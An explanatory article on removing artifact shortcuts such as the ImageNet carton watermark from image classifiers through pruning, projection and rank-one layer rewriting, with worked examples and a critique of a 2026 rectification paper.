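# Editing classifier weights and pruning units to remove artifact shortcuts

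## What does it mean to edit an artifact out of a classifier?

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "carton". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are trained by adjusting millions of numbers until the network gives the right class for a large set of labelled photographs. Any cue that predicts the label helps the network do this. If the photographs of one class often carry a watermark, a web address or a coloured sticker, the network can learn to treat this artifact (a visible mark that is not part of the object) as evidence for the class. A cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general is a shortcut. Some researchers call reliance on a shortcut a Clever Hans effect, after a Berlin horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Once someone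 has found the artifact, they can try to remove its influence by changing the network directly, without retraining it from scratch.

### Cardboard boxes with Chinese watermarks

The best-known case is the "carton" class in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The class holds pictures of cardboard boxes. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, noticed that many of its training images have Chinese characters across the middle, naming a carton factory or a contact there. They suspect that the pattern already existed on the web, where ImageNet's pictures come from. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, report that 43.8% of the carton training images have a watermark or a web address. The web address, or sometimes a timestamp, tends to be in the bottom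 right corner, according to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022).

None of the carton images in ImageNet's validation set, the separate images used to test trained networks, has the Chinese watermark. ResNet-50, a widely used network, classifies only 48% of them correctly, against 76% over all classes. When Li and colleagues laid a translucent line of Chinese text over the centre of every validation image, accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points, from 24 of the 50 images to 44. The network also classified a goldfish and a pencil sharpener as cartons. The added text was the Chinese word for "shortcut", repeated, with no factory name, so the presence of characters seems to matter rather than their meaning. *Mark My Words* (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023) found that the classes "monitor", "broom" and "apron" also respond to Chinese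 characters.

A network comes to work this way through training. At each step, the training algorithm runs the network on a batch of images, compares its scores with the labels, and shifts every weight a little in whichever direction reduces the error. For a watermarked image of a carton, strengthening the link between Chinese characters and "carton" reduces the error. Few images of other classes carry the characters, so little in the data weakens the link.

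Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, give a toy example with points on a plane. Class A lies above class B, and a simple classifier learns a horizontal boundary between them. They then move some of the class A points far to the right, to represent the artifact, and retrain the classifier, which tilts the boundary. It still classifies every training point correctly, so the training results look fine, but a class B point moved far enough to the right is now classified as A.

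The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives several reasons why classifiers often rely on a shortcut even when good evidence is also available. The task consists only of images and labels, which don't specify what makes something a carton. The shortcut may be easier to learn than the real features, or less noisy. A network with enough parameters can also memorise the training images that lack the shortcut, which removes the pressure to learn better features from them.

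An artifact does not always become a shortcut, though. Anders and colleagues also tested a small watermark from the trading site Alibaba, found in the bottom right corner of many carton images, and adding it to other images had only a weak effect. They point out that the watermark appears in many ImageNet classes and that cropping during training may often cut it off.

### Layers, units, weights, and where the mark goes

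A neural network is a chain of layers. The first layer receives the image as a list of numbers giving the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous one, and the last layer produces one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

A unit is one element of a layer. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and, in most designs, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations differ for every image. In a convolutional layer, the kind that makes up most of ResNet-50, a unit is a channel. Each channel slides a small grid of weights across the image and produces a map of activations, which are high wherever the local pattern matches the weights. Bykov and colleagues average this map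 to get one number per channel per image.

All the activations of one layer for one image, taken together as a vector, form the image's representation at that layer. In ResNet-50 the representation just before the last layer has 2,048 entries, and the score for "carton" is a weighted sum of them:

$$s_{\text{carton}} = w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + \dots + w_{2048} a_{2048} + b$$

Here the $a_i$ are activations, the $w_i$ are the weights that lead to "carton", and $b$ is a constant. Suppose unit 7 has a high activation whenever the picture contains Chinese characters, and $w_7$ is a large positive number. That would be the simplest form of the carton shortcut, and setting $a_7$ or $w_7$ to zero would remove it. This is called pruning, while soft pruning scales the number down instead.

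In real networks, an artifact rarely has a unit to itself. Chinese characters may slightly activate forty units, and the same forty may also respond to printed labels, fences or bamboo. The artifact then corresponds to a direction in the space of representations, meaning a particular mixture of units. An editor can try projection, which removes each representation's component along that direction. Another option is rewriting, which makes a small change to one layer's weights so that the input pattern for "Chinese characters" produces the output pattern for something harmless, such as plain cardboard. If the direction or the units also carry useful features, which researchers call entanglement, any of these edits will damage those features along with the artifact.

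Artifacts can also appear at different depths in a network. Anders and colleagues measured how sharply the images of a class split into distinct groups at each layer of VGG-16, an older convolutional network. For "mountain bike", where some photographs have a grey border and a watermark, the split was sharpest at the input. For "swimming trunks", where the suspicious cue was a bare male torso, it was sharpest some layers further in. So simple cues tend to stand out early and complicated ones later, which matters when choosing which layer to edit.

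Coloured patches on skin photographs fit the pattern less well. Linhardt and colleagues found that the patches separate best near the input, while Anders and colleagues got their most precise results from a much deeper layer. This may be entirely because Linhardt and colleagues pasted copies of one patch, whereas Anders and colleagues worked with the real patches, which vary from photograph to photograph, but neither paper tests that explanation.

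### Other test cases

The ISIC 2019 dataset contains photographs of skin lesions with eight diagnoses. Some photographs show a colourful band-aid beside the lesion, but only in the class "melanocytic nevus", an ordinary benign mole. Linhardt and colleagues count band-aids in 1.5% of the training images in that class. Even so, their network learned to use the band-aid as a cue, so it could classify a melanoma photographed next to one as benign.

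In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of one photo collection and placing them on backgrounds from another, so that most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A background is not really a mark on the picture, so calling it an artifact stretches the word, but Waterbirds is the most common benchmark for shortcut repairs.

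**Words on pictures.** CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network that turns an image into a vector and another that turns text into a vector of the same length. Training on hundreds of millions of captioned web images brought the vectors of matching pairs close together. To classify a picture, a user lists candidate class names and picks the one whose vector is nearest to the picture's. In a typographic attack, someone writes or pastes a word onto the picture, and CLIP picks the class the word names instead of the object's class. The benchmark *SwordBench* (2026) lays words over ImageNet pictures and keeps only the class-word pairs in which the word causes a significant loss of accuracy. CLIP has the carton problem as well. Li and colleagues found that adding the Chinese text raised its carton accuracy by 12 to 16 points, and they found watermarked cartons in LAION, a web collection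 used to train some versions of CLIP. Editing out the vulnerability to typographic attacks is awkward because many users want a model that can read text in images.

### Repairing the data or repairing the weights

Traditional repairs work through the training data. An engineer can delete the watermarked images and retrain, but as Anders and colleagues note, this also discards any good evidence in those images, and training a large model twice may take too much compute. The engineer can instead paste the watermark at random onto images of every class, so that it no longer predicts any of them, and continue training. A third approach, to which Sagawa and colleagues contributed, labels every training image for the spurious cue and trains the model to reduce error in the group with the highest error instead of the average error.

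These repairs change the weights too, of course. What sets a direct edit apart is that a person chooses the layer, the units or the direction and calculates the change, where retraining leaves it to the training procedure to find which weights should move. A direct edit is therefore quick and needs far less data, though the kinds of data vary:

| Direct edit | Images with the artifact? | The same images without it? | Class labels? |
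|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a layer | Yes, a few | Yes | No |
| Projection | Yes | No, other clean images will do | No |
| Pruning units that respond to the artifact | Yes | Yes, if the marks are pasted on | No |
| Soft pruning of units that clean images barely use | No | Does not apply | Only for choosing images and strength |
| Methods against planted backdoors | Usually no | Does not apply | Usually yes |

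Pairs of images with and without the mark are easy to make for an overlay if one starts from clean images. Anders and colleagues observe that adding an opaque watermark is easy, while removing one is impossible in principle because the pixels underneath are gone. Bykov and colleagues accordingly stamped random strings of characters on copies of 998 ordinary ImageNet pictures, and these pairs were all they needed to score every unit. Such pairs are harder to make when the artifact is a background, since that requires putting the same bird, for example, in a new setting.

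Soft pruning is meant for a user who has downloaded somebody else's model, has no images containing the artifact, and may not know that an artifact exists. Linhardt and colleagues' rule requires only clean images, but their experiments also used labels to select images that the model already classified correctly and to set the pruning strength based on accuracy.

The methods in the last row come from computer security. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants through the training data, and the trigger is the pattern that sets it off, such as a small grey square that makes the classifier label every image "airplane". An attacker usually puts the trigger on images of other classes and changes their labels, so the trigger is the only thing in the image that predicts the label. A natural artifact appears on real cartons alongside real evidence, so its influence is usually weaker, as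 Anders and colleagues point out.

### Measuring a repair

Clean accuracy is the share of images without the artifact that the classifier gets right. Artifact-test accuracy is the same share after someone has added the artifact to every test image of every class. Linhardt and colleagues build the two test sets from identical pictures, so any difference between them must come from the mark. If only a fraction $p$ of images carries it, the expected accuracy is a straight-line mixture:

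$$\text{accuracy}(p) = (1-p)\cdot\text{clean accuracy} + p\cdot\text{artifact-test accuracy}$$

This test is harsh but not the harshest available, because the marked set includes the class that the artifact favours, and the mark helps the classifier on that class.

For Waterbirds, where every picture has some background, researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four groups of test images formed by bird type and background. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, an ordinary network scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

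Security researchers use attack success rate, the share of images with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class. The same measure works for a natural artifact, as the share of marked non-cartons that the model classifies as "carton". It is useful alongside artifact-test accuracy because a mark can do harm in more than one way. When Li and colleagues added their watermark, ResNet-50's accuracy over all classes fell by 26.7 points, but the average probability it gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points. The comparison is rough because accuracy and average probability are different quantities, but it suggests that many of the new errors went to classes other than carton, perhaps because the text covers part of the object.

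The invented figures below show why one needs these extra measures. They describe a classifier and three attempts to repair it.

| | Clean accuracy | Artifact-test accuracy | Marked non-cartons called "carton" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 50% | 30% |
| Edit A | 76% | 51% | 29% |
| Edit B | 75% | 74% | 1% |
| Edit C | 60% | 60% | 1% |

Edit B is the best of the three. Edit A preserved clean accuracy but had no useful effect, and Edit C closed the gap between the two accuracies only by ruining the classifier's performance.

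We can't distinguish edit A from edit B by their clean accuracy. On an image without Chinese characters, $a_7$ is about zero, so the term $w_7 a_7$ in the carton score is about zero whether $w_7$ is very large or has been pruned. The two networks therefore give the same answers on every clean image. ImageNet's validation set doesn't reveal the carton shortcut for the same reason, since none of its cartons has the watermark. Linhardt and colleagues stress that the loss can't be seen without marked images.

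Measured accuracy can also mislead when the test images come from the same source as the training images, with marks on the same classes. The shortcut raises accuracy on these images, and Anders and colleagues warn that a successful repair should therefore lower it.

Two standards apply to every method below. The first is how much the edit changes besides the classifier's use of the artifact. Average clean accuracy is a weak check on this, because in a 1,000-class problem a class that falls from 100% to zero lowers the average by only 0.1 percentage points. Removing sensitivity to text could do this to "web site" or "book jacket", two classes that Bykov and colleagues found to respond to Latin characters for good reasons. It therefore helps to check accuracy for each class.

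The other standard is whether the repair still works under distribution shift, when the images differ from those used to make it. A watermark can appear in another script, corner or size, and an edit calculated from one version may miss the others. Even a change unrelated to the artifact can matter. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) kept the Waterbirds task the same and changed only the mix of species within the smallest group, and most of the existing methods it tested lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. The paper's proposed method held up better, though on a test designed for the same paper. These were training methods, not weight edits, but they had used far more data than an edit does.

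## How does rewriting a layer make one concept count as another?

Rewriting began with image generators, networks that turn random numbers into new pictures resembling their training photographs. A StyleGANv2 model that generated pictures of churches sometimes put lines of text across the middle or along the bottom, much like stock-photo watermarks. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) removed this text from all the generator's future pictures by changing the weights of a single layer. They used the same method to grow trees out of church towers and put hats on horses. In *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), including Bau, applied the method to classifiers. They wanted a classifier to process one concept as if it were another, for example snow as asphalt, or a handwritten word as blank paper.

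### A layer as a memory

Bau and colleagues treat a layer as a memory that links keys to values. The key represents a concept just before the layer, and the value represents it just after. In a convolutional layer, a key is the list of all channels' activations at one position in the picture, so each picture supplies many keys. The same key tends to match similar things in different pictures, so it makes sense to speak of a key for "watermark" or "tower top".

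In one of their examples, a layer receives 512 channels and produces 256, using 3 × 3 grids of weights. A key then has 512 numbers. Each position affects a 3 × 3 patch of the output, so a value has 256 × 9 = 2,304 numbers. If we arrange the layer's weights as a matrix $W$ with 2,304 rows and 512 columns, looking up a value is a multiplication:

$$v = Wk$$

The idea of a matrix as a memory is old. As Bau and colleagues explain on their project page, Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson described it independently in the 1970s. Suppose all the keys have length one and are at right angles to one another. Then one can store every pair by adding up products:

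$$W = v_1k_1^T + v_2k_2^T + v_3k_3^T + \dots$$

Multiplying $W$ by $k_2$ gives exactly $v_2$, because $k_1^Tk_2$, $k_3^Tk_2$ and so on are all zero. Adding one more product to $W$ stores a new fact and leaves the old ones unchanged.

But a matrix with 512 columns has room for only 512 such keys. A trained layer must handle far more concepts than that, so their keys overlap, and the matrix can store the pairs only approximately. This overlap makes editing difficult, because any change to $W$ that gives "watermark" a new value also shifts the values of all the keys that partly resemble it. The aim is to make the change while shifting the other values as little as possible.

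### The rank-one update

Call the key we want to change $k_*$ and its new value $v_*$. The edited matrix has the form

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}d)^T$$

and its three new symbols have the following meanings.

- $d$ is the direction of the concept we want to change. With a single key it is just $k_*$. With keys from many positions, Santurkar and colleagues take their top eigenvector, which is the direction that accounts for as much of the keys' total squared length as one direction can.
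- $C$ describes which keys the layer ordinarily receives. One runs a large set of ordinary images through the network, collects the keys $k_i$, and adds up the products $k_ik_i^T$. The diagonal of $C$ then gives the total squared activation of each channel, and the other entries give how much two channels are active together. $C^{-1}$ is the inverse of this matrix.
- $\Lambda$ is a column of numbers, one for each row of $W$. It holds the correction to the layer's output.

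Mathematicians call this a rank-one update, because every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same vector. To see what it does, multiply $W'$ by any incoming key $k$:

$$W'k = Wk + \Lambda\,\big(C^{-1}d\cdot k\big)$$

The bracket is a single number that scores how strongly the key contains the concept, with $C^{-1}d$ as the detector. The edited layer adds a correction, $\Lambda$ times this score, to its normal output. If a key scores zero, the output doesn't change. Because there is no threshold, a key that scores half as much as the watermark gets half the correction, even if it has nothing to do with watermarks.

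Once $C$ and $d$ are known, this form also cuts the values to choose in the layer with 512 incoming channels from about 1.18 million weights to the 2,304 entries of $\Lambda$.

Why does the detector include $C^{-1}$? Suppose we used some other detector $u$. The key $k_i$ of an ordinary image would then move by $\Lambda(u\cdot k_i)$. Adding up the squared movements over all ordinary keys gives $\lVert\Lambda\rVert^2\,u^TCu$. To produce the new value, $\Lambda$ has to satisfy $\Lambda(u\cdot k_*) = v_* - Wk_*$, and substituting this gives

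$$\text{damage} = \lVert v_*-Wk_*\rVert^2\;\frac{u^TCu}{(u\cdot k_*)^2}$$

The factor in front depends only on the edit we want, so we choose the detector $u$ that minimizes the fraction, which is $u = C^{-1}k_*$ or any nonzero multiple of it. This detector responds to the key we want to change but gives little weight to channels that are strongly active on ordinary images.

Bau and colleagues reach the same answer from a least-squares problem, which assumes that $W$ already stores its pairs with the smallest possible error. They acknowledge that this is a hypothesis about trained layers. The argument above doesn't depend on it, since it involves only adding up how far the outputs move.

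### An example with two channels

Take a layer with two incoming and two outgoing channels, and ignore the step that replaces negative totals with zero. Channel 1 is active on cardboard and channel 2 on dark strokes. The layer simply copies its input, so $W$ is the identity matrix. Among ordinary images, the layer has met plain cardboard, with key $(1,0)$, nine times, and strokes on some other surface, with key $(0,1)$, once. This gives

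$$C = \begin{pmatrix}9&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

A watermark on cardboard activates both channels, so its key is $(1,1)$. We want the layer to treat it as plain cardboard, so it should output $(1,0)$.

The detector is $C^{-1}k_* = (1/9,\,1)$. It gives the watermark a score of $1/9 + 1 = 10/9$. The output has to change from $(1,1)$ to $(1,0)$, a difference of $(0,-1)$, so $\Lambda = (0,-1)\div 10/9 = (0,-0.9)$. The edited matrix is

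$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\-0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac19&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-0.1&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

Without $C^{-1}$, the detector is the key $(1,1)$ itself, the watermark's score is 2, and $\Lambda$ is $(0,-0.5)$. Both versions produce the value we asked for, but they treat the other keys differently:

| Incoming key | Output before | After the edit | After the edit without $C^{-1}$ |
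|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$, watermark on cardboard | $(1,1)$ | $(1,0)$ | $(1,0)$ |
| $(1,0)$, plain cardboard | $(1,0)$ | $(1,-0.1)$ | $(1,-0.5)$ |
| $(0,1)$, strokes elsewhere | $(0,1)$ | $(0,0.1)$ | $(0,0.5)$ |

Plain cardboard barely moves in the edit with $C^{-1}$ and moves five times as far in the edit without it. The squared movements of the ten ordinary keys sum to $9\times0.01+0.81 = 0.9$ with $C^{-1}$ and $9\times0.25+0.25 = 2.5$ without it.

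The protected version does more damage to strokes on other surfaces, cutting their output from 1 to 0.1, so later layers barely detect them. No choice of detector avoids this kind of loss altogether, because the key $(1,1)$ is the sum of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and a linear layer can't change its output for the sum without changing its output for at least one of the parts. Using $C^{-1}$ shifts the loss onto whatever is rare in the images used to calculate $C$. If a class such as pages of print depends on strokes and has few images in that set, repairing the cartons makes that class harder to recognize.

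### Real layers, and the church watermarks

Real layers contain non-linear steps, so simple division no longer gives $\Lambda$ as it did in the example. Bau and colleagues instead keep the detector fixed and find $\Lambda$ by gradient descent, adjusting it a little at a time until the layer's output for the chosen keys is close to the wanted values. One edit took about eight seconds on a single graphics processor.

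Their watermark test is useful here because it compares rewriting with pruning on the same marks. They marked the text in ten generated pictures, ranked the units by how closely these matched the marked regions, and set the top 30 or the top 60 to zero. For the rewrite they used the same ten pictures to calculate a direction. The wanted value came from one picture in which pruning had removed the watermark cleanly. They then counted the visible marks in 1,000 generated pictures:

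| | Marks in the middle | Marks at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units set to zero | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units set to zero | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one rewrite | 0 | 0 |

Pruning 60 units also began to distort the churches, while the rewrite changed little besides the text. This comparison of side effects is based on sample pictures, not measurements.

They did measure the side effects of another edit, which rewrote the church generator to replace domes with trees. They compared it with two ways of training on the same example. The rewrite correctly changed 49% of dome pixels, and the rest of the picture differed from the original by 0.03 on a scale of visual difference where zero means identical. Training the same layer without restricting the direction of the change converted 41% of the pixels, with a difference of 0.45 elsewhere. Training all the weights converted 10%,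 with a difference of 0.31. So the restriction reduced unwanted changes without making the edit weaker.

Taking the direction from one picture instead of several reduced the share of converted dome pixels to 40%. This suggests collecting several marked images for an artifact that varies in size or position, even though the method can run on one.

### The procedure for a classifier

A classifier doesn't draw anything, so nobody can copy and paste a wanted output into it. Santurkar and colleagues get the wanted value from a second photograph instead. Their running example is a car with wooden wheels, which a classifier might fail to recognise. Applied to an artifact, the steps are:

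1. Make an exemplar, a pair of images $x$ and $x'$ that differ only in the concept. Here $x$ is the clean image and $x'$ is the same image with the mark.
2. Draw a mask over the mark, and shrink it to the size of the layer's map of activations. This says which positions in the layer belong to the mark.
3. Run $x'$ through the network up to the chosen layer and record the keys $k_*$ at the masked positions.
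4. Run $x$ through the network up to and including that layer, and record the values $v_*$ at the same positions.
5. Calculate $d$ from the keys and $C$ from ordinary images.
6. Find the $\Lambda$ that brings the edited layer's outputs for the keys as close as possible to the values.

Written as a formula, with $f$ for the whole layer including its non-linear steps and $S$ for the set of masked positions, the last step is

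$$\min_{\Lambda}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\big\lVert v^*_{ij}-f(k^*_{ij};W')\big\rVert \quad\text{with}\quad W' = W+\Lambda(C^{-1}d)^T$$

With several exemplars, $S$ includes the positions from all of them.

After a successful edit, the later layers receive nearly the same numbers for the marked image as for the clean one, so the mark barely affects their output. The procedure doesn't use class labels. The key describes a wheel or a watermark wherever it occurs, and images of all classes pass through the same layer. An edit made using a photograph of a car with wooden wheels should therefore also work for a truck with wooden wheels.

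Santurkar and colleagues got better results without the mask, by matching the outputs over the whole image, and used this approach in both of their tests on real photographs. The two images are identical outside the mark, so the target there is what the layer already produces. They suspect that including these positions helps preserve the layer's other behaviour. Including them may also help because each position in a deep layer draws on a large area of the image, so traces of the mark spill outside any mask.

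### Six iPods

The first of these tests used a typographic attack on CLIP that Goh and colleagues had described earlier in 2021. Santurkar and colleagues attached a note with the handwritten word "iPod" to six household objects: a teapot, a mug, a flower pot, a roll of toilet paper, a vase and a wine bottle. A version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 classified all six as iPods. It named the objects correctly when the note was blank, so the word caused the errors, not the paper.

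They then used a single exemplar to rewrite one layer so that the text "iPod" would count as blank. One version used the photograph of the teapot with its note, and the other used an ImageNet photograph of a can opener with "iPod" pasted on in type. In both, the clean image was the same picture with a white patch over the text. Both edits corrected all the errors on the six objects.

The typed version is more impressive because an edit made from printed letters on a can opener worked on handwriting attached to other objects. In the handwritten version, the teapot photograph seems to be one of the six test images, which would leave only five new ones.

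The test used only six images, and an edit that worked on just 61% of such photographs would still get all six right about one time in twenty. All six notes also carried the same word, so we can't tell whether the edited CLIP ignores only the word "iPod" or writing in general.

For comparison, they fine-tuned CLIP on the same single exemplar, this time with its class label. Training a layer together with all the later ones corrected many of the errors, though only with carefully chosen settings. Depending on the settings, the model also came to associate the text "iPod" with the class of the training image, or became worse at recognising ordinary photographs of iPods, or both. The new shortcut arose because the model learned only that pictures like its one training image, a teapot with "iPod" on it, are teapots.

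### Snowy roads

Their other real-world test was whether VGG-16 could recognise vehicles and road objects in snow. The original network classified a scooter on a snowy road as a snowmobile, and a car wheel and a traffic light in the snow as snowplows. It had probably learned to use snow as a shortcut for the classes that usually appear with it.

The exemplar was an ImageNet photograph of a police van, with the road marked by hand and covered with a snow texture. The edit rewrote a layer so that snowy road counted as road. The test images were real photographs from Flickr, in seven other road-related classes such as "school bus" and "army tank". The edit improved accuracy in several of these classes, while fine-tuning on the same exemplar brought no improvement.

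This edit could easily reduce accuracy, because snow is legitimate evidence for some classes. Skis, for example, are harder to recognise without visible snow. To check, Santurkar and colleagues used a segmentation model, which labels the regions of an image, to find the 246 images containing snow among ImageNet's 50,000 test images. Accuracy on these fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three correct predictions.

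That loss is small, and it was measured where harm was most likely. But if all three errors fell in one class, that class's accuracy would drop by six percentage points, because it has only 50 test images. The figure is also weak evidence of what happens in a country where most photographs of skiing, snowplows and sled dogs look different from those in ImageNet.

### A larger test with synthetic images

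Santurkar and colleagues describe their test set of real photographs as relatively small, so they built a much larger one automatically. Segmentation models found concepts such as "grass", "sea", "road" or "wheel" in existing photographs, and a style-transfer network, which repaints a picture in the texture of another, changed only those regions. This let them produce many images of snowy roads, wooden wheels and graffiti-covered walls. They applied the process to ImageNet and the scene dataset Places-365, with VGG and ResNet classifiers.

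Each test case combined one concept with one style. The exemplars all came from a single class, chosen at random. The remaining changed images, including those from other classes, were split into a validation set (30%) and a test set (70%). Only images whose original versions the classifier got right counted, because a rewrite can't be expected to fix errors that the new texture didn't cause. One version of the test used the same style picture as the exemplars, and the other used different pictures of the same kind, such as other wooden textures.

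Santurkar and colleagues also limited side effects by requiring that neither an edit nor fine-tuning reduce overall accuracy by more than 0.25 percentage points. Within this limit, they found that both approaches corrected many errors in the class that supplied the exemplars. In other classes, rewriting often reduced errors by more than 20 percentage points with only three exemplars, and the gains carried over to style pictures that weren't used in the edit. Fine-tuning's corrections didn't carry over to other classes, where it often caused more errors than it fixed.

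For a shortcut repair, the effect on other classes matters most, because a watermark does the most damage when it appears on something that isn't a carton. An editor can't make exemplars for all 1,000 classes in advance. The synthetic test is good evidence of how an edit affects other classes because it covers many concepts, styles and networks.

The comparison puts fine-tuning at a greater disadvantage than it would have in practice. With a watermark, an engineer could fine-tune on marked images of every class. Fine-tuning on a handful of images from one class failed here, but that doesn't mean fine-tuning fails in general.

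The accuracy limit is also loose enough that two whole ImageNet classes could fail without breaking it. This may be a concern because, as the worked example above shows, a rewrite mostly harms rare features, and a class that depends on one of them could collapse.

There is also some doubt about which part of the method makes it work. In *Edit at your own risk*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) mainly tested how edited models cope with corrupted images, but they also tried a simpler edit. They kept the rank-one form but let training choose the detector freely, without $C^{-1}$ or any theory of memory. They concluded that much of rewriting's effectiveness comes from the rank restriction alone.

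This result suggests that changing one layer in one direction already achieves a good part of the intended edit. It doesn't refute the argument for $C^{-1}$, which concerns damage to other concepts rather than the edit's success. Their version of rewriting also differed slightly from the original, because their code subtracted the average key before calculating $C$. Results varied a lot with the random starting values, so they ran each edit about ten times and kept the best run.

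### Choosing the layer and the concept

The edit itself needs one exemplar and no labels, but choosing the best run and layer requires a way to compare them. In the synthetic test, Santurkar and colleagues chose the layer and the other settings by checking accuracy on a validation set of changed, labeled images from many classes.

For the real photographs, they reused the settings from the synthetic test, which avoids tuning on the six iPod pictures. In both networks, this meant editing the last of the layers they considered. Somebody editing a familiar network could also reuse such settings, but this may not work for a new kind of artifact, because Anders and colleagues found that different cues stand out at different depths. Bau and colleagues also found that treating a layer as a memory works better in some layers than others. The approach assumes that each position can be looked up separately,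 which held well in their generators from the middle layers on but poorly in the earliest ones. A validation set for choosing settings is easy to make, at least for a watermark.

Santurkar and colleagues note that the model's designer also has to know what to edit and what it should become. The designer can use their synthetic images to help find candidates, by changing one concept at a time and checking which classes lose accuracy. If accuracy on "racing car" falls when only the road changes, the classifier was relying on the road. This works for concepts that a segmentation model can find, such as grass or wheels, but it is less likely to uncover reliance on a web address in the corner of an image.

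Deciding what the concept should become can be harder than finding it. Turning text into blank paper is the right fix for a teapot with a note on it, but the same edit removes useful evidence for a class such as "book jacket". The rewritten layer has no access to the image's class, so it can't apply the edit only to teapots. It can treat the two cases differently only if their keys differ, for example because handwriting on a note and print on a page activate different channels. If the keys are nearly the same, the editor has to choose between leaving the teapot error in place and removing evidence for book jackets.

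None of these experiments started with a cue that the classifier had learned to rely on in training, such as the carton watermark. A 2026 extension of the method addresses cues like this.

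## Can rewriting undo a cue the model learned in training?

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses the rank-one update to repair faults that a classifier learned from its training images. These include planted backdoors, spurious correlations like the carton watermark, and feature leakage, in which the classifier relies partly on uninformative areas of the image, such as an empty patch next to a handwritten digit.

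Each repair needs a marked image and a clean copy of it, as in Santurkar and colleagues' procedure. The edit matches the outputs for the two versions over the whole image, without a mask.

### Is repair easier than adding knowledge?

Yang and colleagues argue that repair is easier than helping a classifier cope with unfamiliar conditions such as snowy roads, as Santurkar and colleagues did, for two reasons. First, the network already gives the right response to the clean image, so the edit only has to redirect the marked image to that response. Second, the artifact appeared in the training data, so its key is among those the layer already handles. They support this argument with two lemmas about unfamiliar conditions and two propositions about repair.

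A key that isn't a combination of the ordinary keys used to calculate $C$ can be split into a combination of them and a leftover part $r$ at right angles to all of them. One lemma proves that the detector $C^{-1}k_*$ for such a key also has a leftover part. Yang and colleagues conclude that the detector's leftover part interferes with what the layer has already learned.

That conclusion doesn't seem to follow. The edit moves an ordinary key only in proportion to the key's score, and a detector pointing along $r$ gives every ordinary key a score of zero. In the damage formula from the previous section, choosing $u = r$ makes the numerator vanish:

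$$r^TCr = \sum_i (k_i\cdot r)^2 = 0$$

So a key with a leftover part is the easiest kind to edit. Suppose the two-channel example had a third channel that was active only on watermarks. A detector that used only this channel would correct the watermark without changing the output for plain cardboard or strokes. The edit might still disturb images unlike those used for $C$, which the lemma doesn't cover. The lemma's condition is probably also rare in practice, because ordinary photographs supply far more keys than a layer has incoming channels, so some combination of them usually matches any new key.

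The other lemma assumes that the error in estimating a key for a new kind of image is at most $\delta/m$, where $m$ is the number of new images available and $\delta$ measures how much they vary. It proves that this bound guarantees an error below $\varepsilon^2$ only if $m$ is at least $\delta/\varepsilon^2$. But the real error could be much smaller than the bound, even with few images. Santurkar and colleagues corrected their six iPod errors with one photograph of a can opener.

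The propositions are also weaker than they look. According to one, no part is left over if the keys used to calculate $C$ include the artifact's own key. This is true by definition, and would be equally true for snowy roads if the images behind $C$ included a snowy road. The other assumes that training drives the total error to zero, and that this total includes a term for the distance between the network's output on the marked or cleaned image and the wanted key. That term then also goes to zero, however few images there are. Ordinary classifier training compares class scores with labels and has no such term.

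Only the informal argument remains, and half of it also applies to snow, where the wanted value was the network's own response to a clean road. A learned cue may still be easier to edit, because a network that has seen hundreds of copies of one logo probably represents it with a strong and consistent key. Yang and colleagues don't edit the same mark in a network that never relied on it, which would test this.

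### Finding the layer to edit

Santurkar and colleagues edited a late layer in both of their real-world tests. To see how much the choice of layer matters, Yang and colleagues edited eight layers of a ResNet-18 separately and measured how far each edit reduced the network's false confidence. They tested backdoors and spurious correlations on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The best layer to edit differed between the datasets and between the two kinds of fault.

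Trying every layer is slow in a deep network, so they estimate which one to edit. They use an attribution method, which divides a change in the network's output among its activations. Take a backdoored network that classifies a photograph of an agama (a lizard) correctly, but calls it a tench (a fish) once it carries the trigger. Blend the marked picture gradually into the clean one and record how sensitive the output is to each activation along the way. The attribution of activation $i$ in layer $l$ is

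$$M^l_i = (a_i - \tilde a_i)\times\text{average sensitivity of the output to activation } i$$

where $a_i$ is the activation for the clean image and $\tilde a_i$ is the activation for the marked one. A third lemma states that the attributions in any layer add up to the same total, the difference between the two outputs, which puts the layers on an equal footing. With this formula the equality is exact only if the activations change at a steady rate during the blending. That holds for the input pixels but generally not for deeper layers.

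The equal totals can't rank the layers, so the score uses sizes instead:

$$\hat G_l = \big\lVert M^l\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T\big\rVert_F$$

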